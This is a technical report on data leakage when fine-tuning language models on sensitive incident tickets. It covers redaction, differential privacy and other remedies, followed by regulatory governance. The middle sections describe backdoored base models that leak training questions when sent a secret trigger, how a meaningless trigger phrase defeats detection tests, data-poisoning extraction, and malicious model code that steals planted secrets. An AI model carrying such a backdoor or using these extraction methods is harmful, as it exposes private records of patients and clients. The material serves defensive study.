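Redaction made almost no difference in this test because it left the secret, a drug name, in place. The researchers used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which looks for names of people, addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers. The test therefore didn't measure how well redaction protects the names it does remove, but it does show that anything a filter misses remains as exposed as before. In one printed example, the filter removed the patient's name, address and social security number but left her date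 of birth.

A standard filter will probably also miss much of the sensitive information in security records, such as server names, project code names and descriptions of unrepaired flaws. A team has to add its own rules for these and check a sample by hand. Szep and colleagues found that a language model detected nearly every name in the hospital letters but also flagged many words that were not names. The names it missed were mostly variants of ones it had found elsewhere. Redaction can also make the data less useful. If a filter replaces every server name with the same placeholder, the model cannot learn that an attacker moved from one machine to another. Giving each server its own consistent substitute, such as "server A" or "server B", avoids this.

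The experiment did not test deduplication, but its results for repeated canaries suggest what it could achieve. Reducing 64 copies to one would have cut Qwen's chance of producing the secret from 99 to about 16 percent, and gpt-oss-20b's from 69 percent to almost nothing. Deduplication reduces the model's usefulness only slightly if the copies add no information. However, it cannot protect a secret that appears only once, and removing exact copies leaves replies and reports that repeat the same passage with small changes.

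### Synthetic records

A team can have a language model rewrite each record instead of deleting details, then train only on the rewritten records. Plain paraphrasing cut exposure by only about half, because the paraphrases often kept the drug name. The privacy-aware version also instructed the rewriting model to replace rare details with plausible fictional ones. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, exposure fell almost to the level of a model not trained on the records. Models fine-tuned on the rewritten records predicted unseen medical records nearly as well as models fine-tuned on the originals.

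GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so using it means sending the original records to an outside company, which many teams adopt open models to avoid. The small open-weight rewriter, Qwen3.5-4B, protected the data much less. When Qwen was also the model being trained, 24 of the 100 secrets still ranked first. A larger local model might do better, because stronger rewriters generally leaked less.

Privacy-aware rewriting also changes facts. In one example, GPT-5.5 turned a 29-year-old heart bypass patient into a 42-year-old who had had a different procedure. Zhao and colleagues measured usefulness by how well a model predicts medical records, which would not reveal every such error. A similar change to an incident report could replace the attacker's technique with another but leave the label the same, and the model would learn a false association. Rare details are also often the most valuable in security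 work. A team would need to tell the rewriter which technical facts to keep and compare rewritten samples with the originals.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, *M* the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and *S* any set of possible results. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

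Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Including a record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance δ. At ε = 1 this factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is about 2,981.

Suppose a model trained without a certain customer's ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of naming that customer. Including the ticket can raise the chance to at most 2.7 in a million at ε = 1, but to as much as 2,981 in a million, about 0.3 percent, at ε = 8. The allowance δ adds another 10 in a million to these limits at the setting that both Szep and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used. If the chance without the ticket were one in 1,000, the limit at ε = 8 would exceed 100 percent and so guarantee nothing.

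Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each example can move the weights in a training step and then adding random noise. Actual leakage can be far below the guaranteed limit. In the canary experiment, exposure at ε = 8 was close to that of an untuned model, even for secrets repeated 64 times. The formal guarantee is much weaker for repeated records, because *k* copies raise the factor to *e*<sup>*k*ε</sup>. This is another reason to remove duplicates first, or to apply the limit to all of a customer's records together.

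The loss of usefulness varies widely. With ε = 6, Szep and colleagues cut the average number of hospital names the model produced without a hint from 1,562 to 327, while the score for follow-up plans fell only from 0.719 to 0.701. On the synthetic financial documents, accuracy fell from 87 to 75 percent and the number of correct names barely changed. Results were worst on the pathology reports, which had about 2,000 training examples. The score fell from 0.86 to 0.55, and the model produced more sensitive items than after ordinary fine-tuning. A team with a few thousand tickets may face a similar loss.

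Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that differential privacy reduced memorization to the level of an untrained model only when most of the gains from fine-tuning were lost. Their own method, TRAP, needs no list of sensitive items. It splits the training data in half, trains a model on each half, and adds a penalty when one model predicts a token better than the other by more than a set threshold. TRAP removed most of the memorization with little loss of usefulness, but it has no formal guarantee, and the final model learns directly from only half the data.

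Another option is to fine-tune normally and then train the model to prefer answers with sensitive items masked. This worked best on the largest model for which Szep and colleagues compared remedies, Llama 3.1 8B. When given the first letter, the model produced 43 hospital names, down from 7,564. Its task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. However, the training may have suppressed the names without removing them from the model, and the Enron experiment suggests that later training can bring back information a model rarely gives out.

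### Combining two models at the point of use

In February, Segal and colleagues published a method that leaves training alone and changes how the system produces its answers. The team divides its records into two halves and fine-tunes one model on each. To choose the next token, the system compares the two models' preferences and, for each candidate token *y*, takes the lower one:

combined(*y*) ∝ min(*r*₁(*y*), *r*₂(*y*)).

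Here *r*(*y*) is a model's probability for *y* divided by the geometric mean of its probabilities for all tokens. If only one half of the data contains a customer's account number, fine-tuning raises the number's relative probability in only one model, and taking the minimum discards that increase. Before this step, the system keeps only the ten most influential changes that fine-tuning made to each model's relative probabilities and resets the rest to the base model's values.

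In their tests, average canary exposure fell from 28 bits to 1.4, the same as for canaries outside the training data. The share of ten-digit numbers that an attacker could extract in full fell from 73 percent to below 0.1 percent. The combined system predicted unseen text at least as well as a single fine-tuned model. It still leaked a little information about ordinary training text. Given the start of a mathematical abstract from the training data, the attack predicted the next token correctly 46 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent without protection and 38 percent for unseen abstracts.

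The proof limits how much more likely the combined system is to produce a token than a comparable system that never saw the record. This guarantee is different from differential privacy, and it depends on each secret being in only one half of the data. An administrator's account name that appears in hundreds of tickets would almost certainly end up in both halves. A team can reduce this problem by putting all the records about one customer or incident in the same half. The team also has to run three models for every answer, although they can run at the same time. The protection applies only to the combined output, so anyone who obtains the two fine-tuned models can attack each separately.

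A team can test whichever remedy it chooses by planting canaries in its own data. It might add 100 invented tickets containing fake customer names, server names and passwords, some of them in several copies, and put them through the same redaction and training as the real tickets. The team then measures the exposure of the fake values in the finished model and compares it with that of similar values it left out of training. If the model reproduces none of the 100 secrets, the true reproduction rate for secrets of that kind could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

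## Base models altered to steal the data they are later trained on

The leaks described so far came from ordinary training, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues found in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2025) that the supplier of a base model can also prepare it to leak. The supplier trains an open-weight model to repeat questions from its training data when given a secret instruction, then publishes it. A team downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private records. When the finished model is in service, the supplier sends it the secret instruction, and it repeats questions from the team's data. The supplier only has to be able to send the model text and read its replies, and doesn't need access to the team's records, computers or weights.

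The altered model learns to answer the secret instruction with the questions it predicts users would ask, rather than with a fixed list. Fine-tuning on the team's records changes those predictions. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the words the model predicted in users' questions with the words it produced under the secret instruction. The KL divergence between the two (zero for identical distributions) was 0.61 for an unaltered model and 0.11 for an altered one.

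The attack targets the questions in the training data because an attacker who has a question can ask the model for its answer. In a triage assistant, the question is usually the alert or ticket, which contains the host names, client names and incident details.

### Training on questions as well as answers

A fine-tuning record for a chat model consists of a question followed by an answer. Training reduces an error called the loss, and the software can count that error over the whole record:

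loss = −Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens), summed over the question and the answer.

The training loss can sum over both the question and the answer, or over the answer alone. The model reads the question either way, but only the first setting trains it to predict, and so memorise, the question. Zhang and colleagues identify that setting, which was the default in version 0.15.1 of TRL, Hugging Face's popular fine-tuning library, as the cause of the leak.

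To measure leakage, they compared each output with the closest training question:

match = 2*p* / (*a* + *b*),

where *p* is the number of tokens that agree from the start, and *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two texts. An exact copy scores 100 percent. With an altered Qwen2.5-7B, the average match was 29.8 percent after training on whole records and 5.2 percent after training on answers alone. An unaltered model trained on whole records scored 13.4 percent, so in this test the setting mattered more than the tampering.

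Training on answers alone requires no extra computation, though Zhang and colleagues did not measure how it affects the quality of the model's answers. It also does not protect the answers. If analysts' replies name the client and the affected server, the model still trains on those names.

A later experiment suggests that some questions still leak too. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested a related attack that plants records in the fine-tuning data. In one case, training on answers alone cut the share of questions recovered almost word for word from 6.5 to 1.7 percent. Without the attack, the share was 1.2 percent.

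### What altered and unaltered models gave up

Zhang and colleagues altered four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on two datasets of 5,000 records. One dataset, Dolly, contains general requests, and the other adds questions about finance. The table gives the average match when the attacker knows a question's first word and keeps the best of ten outputs.

| Model | Dolly, unaltered | Dolly, altered | Finance, unaltered | Finance, altered |
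|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 23.5% | 49.4% | 19.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 29.8% | 81.5% | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0% | 81.3% | 38.2% | 76.5% |

The difference is clearer in exact copies. On Dolly, the altered Qwen2.5-7B reproduced 39.6 percent of the questions word for word (1,980 of 5,000), while the unaltered model reproduced 9.1 percent (455) in response to the same instruction. Getting the base model from an honest supplier would therefore have prevented about three-quarters of this leak.

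In what the researchers call practical settings, where the attacker has to guess how questions begin, the attacker recovered at most 76.3 percent of the training questions, or about 3,815. In the most favourable setting, the attacker knew every first word and how many questions began with it, and recovered 94.9 percent from Qwen2.5-32B, but this took 200 outputs per training question, a million in all.

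The practical setting was easier for the attacker than it sounds, because the list of common first words came from three public datasets, including Dolly, the dataset under attack. However, a version of the attack that did not guess first words still recovered 41.3 percent of Dolly's questions from 15,000 outputs.

### A second test with much lower figures

Furukawa and Oprea ran the altered-model attack again in September 2026, on four models and three datasets. It recovered between 0.2 and 5.7 percent of the questions, even though they also counted copies with small changes. The altered model leaked more than an unaltered one in only six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

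Several differences probably contributed, though Furukawa and Oprea did not test them one at a time. They fine-tuned for three passes through the data instead of five, and collected tens of thousands of outputs, whereas the practical attack by Zhang and colleagues used up to 100,000 even for its shortest list of first words. Two of their datasets had longer questions, averaging 64 and 170 tokens, compared with 12 in the finance data that both teams used. On those two datasets, they also questioned the unaltered models by topic, which extracts more than guessing first words does and so narrows the gap between the unaltered and altered models.

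The 76.3 percent figure is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast. Security tickets tend to be long, which probably makes them harder to recover exactly, but a thief could learn which client had a breach from only part of a ticket.

Even when a team's base model is trustworthy, an outsider can steal training data by contributing records to the fine-tuning set and then questioning the finished model. When the attacker supplied 100 of 5,140 records, the share of other people's questions recovered from Qwen2.5-14B rose from 2.4 to 8.4 percent. The best of four kinds of filter caught 39 percent of the planted records. A security company that trains on tickets or phishing reports from customers gives outsiders a way to plant such records.

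### Defences that failed

A user might test a downloaded model for tampering by asking it to repeat its training questions and checking whether it reproduces unusually many. This worked when the secret instruction was an ordinary sentence. Given a differently worded request, the altered Qwen2.5-7B reproduced 26.7 percent of the questions, compared with 4.6 percent for an unaltered model. When Zhang and colleagues used a meaningless phrase instead, the same test recovered only 6.2 percent, too close to normal to raise suspicion, while an attacker who knew the phrase could still recover 35.9 percent.

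Fine-tuning for longer made the leak worse. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights, a common way to save money, barely helped with Qwen and reduced the best-of-ten match for Llama 3.1-8B from 81.5 to 72.0 percent. Rounding the finished weights did not help. Safety training made Llama refuse 12 percent of the extraction requests, but the attacker could discard the refusals and ask again.

Differential privacy did stop the attack. On a set of mathematics problems, it cut the average match from 50.9 percent to about 1 percent, but it also cut the share of problems the model solved from 14.0 percent to between 1.2 and 4.6 percent. Training also needed about one and a half times as much memory and time. The hospital models of Szep and colleagues lost far less performance under differential privacy, so a team would have to measure the loss on its own task.

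General benchmarks did not reveal the tampering. The altered Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3 percent on a test of general knowledge, the same as the unaltered model. The scanners described earlier are also poorly suited to detecting this backdoor, because its response changes with the team's data. Wen and colleagues' *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) recommends that developers publish checksums and that users insist on them. Checksums would expose a third party's altered copy of Llama or Qwen, which is in effect what Zhang and colleagues made, but not tampering by the original developer.

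### Attacks that need more access, or different access

Two papers had already shown in 2024 that an altered base model can expose fine-tuning data, though under different conditions. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) edited a model's weights to create what they call data traps. When a training example activates a neuron, the neuron's weights change by a multiple of that example, which leaves a copy of it in the weights. They set up neurons that each respond to very few examples and switch off after the first, so later training does not overwrite the copy.

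Someone who reads the finished weights can then reconstruct the example. The researchers recovered dozens of examples this way from image classifiers and from BERT, an older text model. When they could only query the model, they succeeded only with simple models. They tested classifiers whose owners retrained every weight, so the results don't directly cover today's chat models.

Feng and Tramèr also found that leakage came close to the limit guaranteed by differential privacy when the base model was built to reveal whether a chosen record was in the training data. With an ordinary base model, leakage can stay far below that limit. They conclude that a loose setting, such as ε above 8, is unsafe when the team does not trust the model's supplier.

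The second paper, *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), altered GPT-2 so that it would memorise more of the data it was later fine-tuned on. The attacker needs data similar to the team's fine-tuning data and a service that reports the probability the model assigns to a given text, which many services don't do. When the attack was set to wrongly flag one in 10,000 records that were not in the training data, the attacker could identify 8 to 131 times as many training records with the altered model as with an ordinary GPT-2. Random guessing would identify only one training record in 10,000 at that setting, so even the larger multiple may be a small share of the data.

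Liu and colleagues also extracted three email addresses from the Enron collection despite very strict differential privacy (ε = 0.05), using a redacted copy of the data. An ordinary base model exposed none. Repetition may partly explain the leak, since an address that occurs in 100 emails raises the limiting factor from about 1.05 to *e*<sup>5</sup>, or 148. The attacker in this scenario also publishes plausible advice on fine-tuning the model, so a team should choose its own settings instead of copying them from an unfamiliar model card.

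Malicious code supplied with a model can steal passwords more easily than these methods. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted random secrets, such as API keys, in the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of them, while malicious Python code recovered more than 98 percent. The code found the secrets during training and made the model memorise them. The attacker then retrieved them through ordinary queries, so training on an offline computer did not prevent the theft. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older method, since a success also required a check code that only the new method produces.

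Four code scanners raised no alerts about this code, and 30 reviews by AI models did not identify it as an attack. Li and colleagues advise against running code that comes with a model, but nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required it.

### Who can reach the finished model

All of these attacks are laboratory demonstrations, and each requires the attacker to have access to the model after the team has trained it. That requirement matters more to a security team than the exact recovery rate.

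A triage assistant that only the team's own analysts can use is fairly safe from its supplier. The supplier could still query it through an insider or a stolen account. The supplier could also plant the secret instruction in a log that the assistant reads, but would then need to get the reply back, and limits on outbound traffic block most ways of doing that. Each planted line would also yield only one reply, while the experiments used thousands.

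A model shared only with partners can still be riskier than an internal one. In federated training, several organisations train a common model and exchange changes to its weights instead of their records. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a model altered for federated training that let an attacker recover 59 to 79 percent of the training samples, in wording close in meaning to the original. Companies that pool incident data this way should treat the exchanged updates as sensitive.

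If the model runs in a customer-facing service, the supplier can query it by opening an account. The main obstacle is then the number of requests needed. At 1,000 requests a day, collecting 15,000 outputs takes 15 days and collecting 100,000 takes 100 days, although the supplier can use several accounts. The operator can limit requests and look for customers who repeatedly send the same odd message. It can also block replies that match long passages of the training data, a defence that Zhang and colleagues suggest for future research but did not test. Training on answers alone should come first, because it reduces how much training data the model can leak.

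Keeping the base model's name secret offers little protection, because an attacker can alter the model to give a second hidden response that identifies models fine-tuned from it. When Zhang and colleagues added such a response, it appeared after fine-tuning in 99 percent of replies from Qwen2.5-7B and 81 percent of those from Llama 3.1-8B.

Once a team republishes its fine-tuned model on a hub, anyone can query it without limits or logs, calculate the probabilities used in the *PreCurious* attack, and search the weights for training examples trapped there. The team cannot recall downloaded copies. A security company that wants to release a model should train that version only on records it is willing to publish.

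## Governing regulated information in a security team's training data

The records a security team trains models on usually contain regulated information, meaning data whose disclosure a law or contract restricts, such as health records and card numbers. The team has to decide which records to use, who may see them and how to delete them later.

A hypothetical US hospital group runs a clinic in Ireland, takes card payments and does medical research under a US defence contract. Its security team wants to fine-tune an open-weight model on 40,000 old incident tickets so that the model can draft triage notes for the team's analysts. In one ticket, a nurse reports that she emailed a patient's scan results to the wrong address. An analyst has pasted in the whole email, along with the nurse's user name and her computer's network address.

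### The rules that apply to the tickets

HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, covers information about identifiable patients. It lets a hospital use that information for its own operations, and the group's lawyers could argue that these include defending its network. The group would have to limit the use to the minimum necessary, and any outside company that handled the tickets would have to accept HIPAA duties by contract. These limits do not apply to de-identified data, which is why *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes its purpose as legal rather than technical.

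HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify a record. Under safe harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient, including names, record numbers, IP addresses, device serial numbers and dates more precise than a year. The hospital must also not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains. Under expert determination, someone with statistical expertise concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the reasons.

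Safe harbor is a poor fit for incident tickets because a ticket does not qualify if the filter misses even one patient's name. Safe harbor also requires removing the IP address of a patient who logged in to the hospital's website but not that of an attacker, and a filter can rarely distinguish the two. Removing both would hide the attacker. Expert determination is more realistic because an expert can take into account the filter's measured error rate and the people who will have access.

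The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to the Irish clinic's tickets and protects staff as well as patients. The clinic collected the data to resolve incidents, so it may train a model on them only if training is compatible with that purpose, the people concerned consent, or a law allows it. It must use no more personal data than the training requires. People can also ask the clinic to erase their data in some circumstances, and it normally has a month to respond. *AI model developers to see EU privacy watchdogs' guidelines* (Newman, 2026) reported in April that European regulators intended to issue guidance during 2026 on how AI models may reuse data.

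The clinic also needs a legal basis for the training, most likely legitimate interest. This basis requires a lawful interest, a real need for the personal data, and a judgement that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, lists better threat detection as a possible legitimate interest in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

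Health data need a further exception, and legitimate interest is not one. The EDPB also cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item makes it unlawful to use the whole collection, unless an exception applies. The hospital therefore has good reason to start by separating out the clinic's tickets that contain health details.

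Card companies impose their own rules by contract, through a standard called PCI DSS. A merchant may not keep a card's security code after authorising a payment, even in encrypted form, and may store the full card number only in a form that nobody can read without a key. The standard covers every system that stores or processes card numbers, so one ticket containing a card number could make the training server subject to it. Card numbers are easy to find because they have a few standard lengths and a check digit that nine out of ten random numbers fail. A triage model learns nothing useful from them, so they can be removed.

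The defence contract involves controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified material that the US government still requires contractors to protect, such as technical details of a defence project. Contractors must normally keep it on systems that meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171, and they may share some of it only with certain people. A model trained on it could repeat it to an analyst who is not allowed to see it.

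### When a model counts as personal data

If the fine-tuned model contains personal data, the hospital's GDPR duties extend to every copy of the model. Regulators have disagreed about whether language models contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that they do not store it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case.

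Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could obtain personal data about people in its training set, whether by querying the model or inspecting its weights. This must hold for every person in the data and every method that someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators may expect less testing of an internal model than of a public one.

Whether a model counts as anonymous also depends on its purpose. A model designed to supply information about people in its training data cannot be anonymous. The hospital's model might count as anonymous if it only drafts notes in a standard format, but not if the team trained it to answer questions about what a particular employee had done.

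A hospital that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB expects records of the data sources, the steps taken to remove personal data, and the tests, including who ran them and how. If a regulator cannot confirm the claim from these records, it can find that the hospital has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. The opinion also affects the choice of base model, since regulators may ask whether the hospital checked that the original developer trained it lawfully.

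The EU's highest court has since ruled on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the judgment in *EDPS v SRB* means that such data might not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. The ruling is little help to the hospital, which still has the original tickets. Anyone with access to the ticket system could search for a sentence from a redacted ticket and find the full version.

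Hiring a contractor to do the training would not help either. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026, a contractor working on a hospital's behalf has to treat the data as personal if the hospital could identify people from them. The EDPB took comments until 30 October, so the final version may differ.

Courts have since sided with AI developers in two prominent cases. Freshfields (2025), another law firm, reported that in May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts and found that the plan complied with the GDPR. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. Neither case involved an employer training a model on confidential security records, so the hospital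 should not rely on them.

The law may also change. In November, Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) still described the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, as a proposal. The European Commission's original text included an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI training set despite efforts to remove them. The hospital is in this situation, but it cannot rely on the exception unless it becomes law.

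### Orders to delete a model

European regulators can order a company to erase a model it trained unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) advises them to consider whether a less severe remedy would be enough, such as erasing part of the data or retraining the model. It cites no case in which a regulator has ordered a model erased.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used settlements to make companies delete models and algorithms built on personal data. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data collected from children without their parents' permission. In a 2023 settlement, the camera company Ring agreed to delete models derived from private home videos that its staff had viewed. Later that year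 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar term for its face-recognition system.

In each case, the FTC had accused the company of obtaining or using the data improperly. None of the cases concerned security tickets, and the FTC generally has no authority over non-profits, which include many US hospitals. Still, the orders covered the models as well as the data. A hospital that cannot say which tickets went into which model might have to delete all its models.

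### What the security agencies advise

Privacy law contains little technical detail on how the hospital should protect the files. In May 2025, agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand provided more in a joint sheet on AI data security, which makes ten recommendations (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025).

| Recommendation | Most specific advice | What the hospital must decide |
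|---|---|---|
| Use reliable data and track its origin | Keep a signed record of changes that nobody can rewrite | Which tickets are reliable |
| Protect data from alteration | Compare checksums | How often to check |
| Sign each revision | Use signatures that resist quantum computers | Who may edit a ticket |
| Use trusted infrastructure | Process data in isolated, secure areas | Which machines may hold tickets |
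| Classify data and control access | Classify a model's output at the level of its input | The levels, and who has access to each |
| Encrypt data | Use AES-256, a standard encryption method | Who holds the keys |
| Store data securely | Use devices that meet the FIPS 140-3 standard | The level of protection |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Consider masking, differential privacy or federated training | Which technique, and how much accuracy to give up |
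| Delete data securely | Erase or overwrite drives before reuse | When to delete, and what to do with trained models |
| Reassess risks | Follow NIST's risk frameworks | How much risk to accept |

The agencies give their most specific advice on ordinary computer security. They set no limit on how many identifiers can be missed when data is de-identified, and they recommend no value of ε for differential privacy. A hospital could therefore encrypt, sign and certify every file and still train its model on patients' names.

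Under the advice on classifying output, if one training ticket contains controlled defence information, analysts would have to treat all of the model's output as controlled. It is much easier to leave the defence tickets out of the training data.

The permanent record of changes can conflict with the right to erasure. If the record contains the text of the tickets, the hospital cannot erase a patient's data without damaging the record. The agencies accept that teams may need to delete old material but do not explain how to reconcile deletion with a permanent record. One solution is to record only random ticket numbers, checksums and dates, and keep the text elsewhere.

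Agencies from eight countries cover the wider supply chain in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ). They revised this guidance in March 2026. The main additions include advice to quarantine and test data before use, according to the list of changes in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

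Under that advice, a team first scans outside data on an isolated system for malicious content, signs of poisoning and watermarks, and moves the data to internal systems only after they pass. The hospital wrote its own tickets, but they contain phishing emails, attackers' commands and text taken from malware, so it should quarantine them too. The agencies leave each team to decide what counts as a pass.

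The agencies also leave a difficult choice about synthetic data. They advise teams to prefer real data because generated data can introduce bias, but they also suggest generating synthetic records when the real ones are sensitive. Each organisation has to set its priorities through its own risk assessment. The agencies acknowledge that anonymising data can reduce the harm from extraction attacks but does not stop them.

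### Who decides what

The hospital can divide the work into eight decisions, each with a named person who can stop the project. The security team wants the model, so it should not make all the decisions.

| Decision | Who approves it | What that person needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Head of security operations | Ticket counts by type, with the regulated information in each |
| Legal basis | General counsel | A written purpose and advice from the privacy staff |
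| Exclusion | Privacy officer, plus the research contracts manager for defence tickets | The kinds of incident that would disappear |
| Redaction | Privacy officer | Rates of missed and wrongly removed items |
| Access | Chief information security officer | The people who can open each copy |
| Release | Chief information security officer and privacy officer together | Leak tests by someone who did not train the model |
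| Logging | Privacy officer | What the logs contain and how long they last |
| Retention and deletion | Records manager | A list of every dataset, model and copy |

The table leaves out the clinic's data protection officer, a post that the GDPR requires in many organisations. The officer advises on the project and monitors it, so they should not approve work that they may later have to criticise.

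### Inventory, legal basis and exclusion

The team starts by finding out what the tickets contain. It could read 500 random tickets and mark every identifier, then also use the marked tickets to test the redaction filter. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that companies collecting training data from websites make a similar inventory.

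A sample can miss rare but serious items. If 40 of the 40,000 tickets contain defence information, a random sample of 500 has about a 60 percent chance of missing all of them. The team should also search all the tickets for known patterns, such as contract numbers, card numbers and the format of patient record numbers. Attachments and screenshots need their own search, because a text filter cannot detect text in images.

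For the legal basis, the general counsel needs a narrow purpose, such as "drafting triage notes for the hospital's own analysts". The EDPB expects a developer to specify the type of model, what it will do, and whether it is for internal use or for sale. Sharing the model with other hospitals later would be a new purpose, and the group would have to repeat the assessment.

Exclusion, which means leaving out whole tickets, works even when a filter would miss some identifiers, so it suits the most sensitive material. The hospital should exclude the defence tickets, complaints about named employees, and the Irish clinic's tickets that contain health details. It can keep tickets with card numbers or passwords if it removes those items and cancels the passwords.

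### What redaction leaves behind

Suppose the remaining tickets contain an average of three identifiers each, and the redaction filter catches 98 percent of them. Without any exclusions, the number missed would be

40,000 × 3 × (1 − 0.98) = 2,400.

Excluding 5,000 typical tickets would lower the number of missed identifiers only from 2,400 to 2,100. If each miss were independent, the 2,400 would be spread over about 2,350 tickets, or 5.9 percent of the total. But they would probably cluster, because a filter that misses an unusual name once tends to miss it again.

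The 98 percent figure is an estimate. If the filter missed 30 of the 1,500 identifiers in the team's sample, the true miss rate could be about 1.4 to 2.8 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That would leave between 1,700 and 3,400 identifiers in the data, and clustering would widen the range.

A second filter would reduce the total to 48 identifiers if it caught 98 percent of what the first had missed. It is unlikely to do so well, because both filters tend to miss the same misspelled names and odd formats. If it caught half, 1,200 identifiers would remain. People could read every ticket instead, but at two minutes each this would take more than 1,300 hours, and tired readers also miss names.

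Even a small residue of identifiers matters legally. Under the EDPB draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the anonymisation works for everyone in it. If some people remain identifiable and the hospital does not handle their records separately, it has to treat the entire dataset as containing personal data. The hospital cannot separate the 2,400 identifiers because it does not know where they are, so it should assume that the GDPR still applies to the clinic's redacted tickets.

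The number that would leak depends heavily on the model. At the rates Zhao and colleagues measured for secrets that appeared only once in the training data, an attacker who already had the surrounding text could recover about 380 of the 2,400 from one of their models and probably none from the other.

### Access, and Microsoft's 38 terabytes

Only the few people who prepare the data need the original tickets. The engineers who train the model can work with the redacted version, and most analysts need only the finished model. If an outside company hosts the training, the NCSC-NZ guidance suggests a contract that restricts how that company may use the data and gives the customer audit rights.

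Data can also leak when people share files, without any attack on a model. In September 2023 the security company Wiz reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of private data. The researchers had posted a link on a public GitHub page so that people could download image-recognition models, but the link opened their whole storage account. The account included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

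The link worked from July 2020 until June 2023, when Wiz alerted Microsoft and the company disabled it. The researchers had last set it to expire in 2051. It also let visitors change and delete files, so an attacker could have replaced the shared models with malicious ones. Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data.

Redacting the training data would not have protected those backups, which were not part of it. The hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the tickets in a storage account that holds nothing else and giving access to named people instead of anyone with a link. If it has to use a link, the link should open a single folder, be read-only and expire within days.

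### Leak tests and logs

Before release, someone who did not train the model should try to extract data from it. The EDPB lists several attacks to test, including membership inference and attempts to make the model repeat its training text. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to that kind of attack.

Planted secrets make the results easier to interpret. If a test used 100 planted secrets and none leaked, up to about 72 of the 2,400 missed identifiers could still leak. With 1,000 planted secrets and no leaks, that upper limit falls to about seven. These limits hold only if the planted secrets resemble the items the filter misses, so the team should copy the formats of those items, including the misspellings.

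The test should also separate memorization from correct guesses. The EDPB draft proposes comparing two versions of the data, one with a person's records and one without. If an attacker can infer the same fact from both, the inference does not depend on that person's records. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared two models in much the same way to measure memorization. The hospital could train a second model without a few hundred of the tickets and check whether the first reveals more about the people in those tickets.

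After release, the hospital needs logs of who used the model, when, and which records it retrieved. The NCSC-NZ guidance also recommends monitoring a model's inputs and outputs for problems such as sensitive information in an answer. But a log of every question and answer soon becomes another collection of patient data. The hospital could keep the full text for 30 days, with access limited to investigators, and after that keep only user names, times and ticket numbers.

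If the team later wants to train on these conversations, especially the ones that analysts corrected, it should put them through the whole procedure again. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly advise teams to repeat their checks whenever new data or user feedback enters a model.

### Deleting tickets and models

HIPAA requires the hospital to document security incidents and keep that documentation for six years, so it cannot simply delete its old tickets. This does not justify keeping the extra copies made for training. The team can delete the unredacted working copies as soon as it finishes redaction, and keep the redacted dataset only while it uses a model trained on it.

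If a former patient of the Irish clinic asks it to erase her data and has a right to this, the clinic has to find her tickets in the training set as well as in the main system. It can easily remove them from the dataset, but what the model learned from them stays in the weights. If the clinic cannot show that her data are unrecoverable, the safest remedy is to retrain the model without her tickets and delete the old version. Retraining every three months would often be too slow for the GDPR's one-month deadline, although the regulation allows two more months for complex requests.

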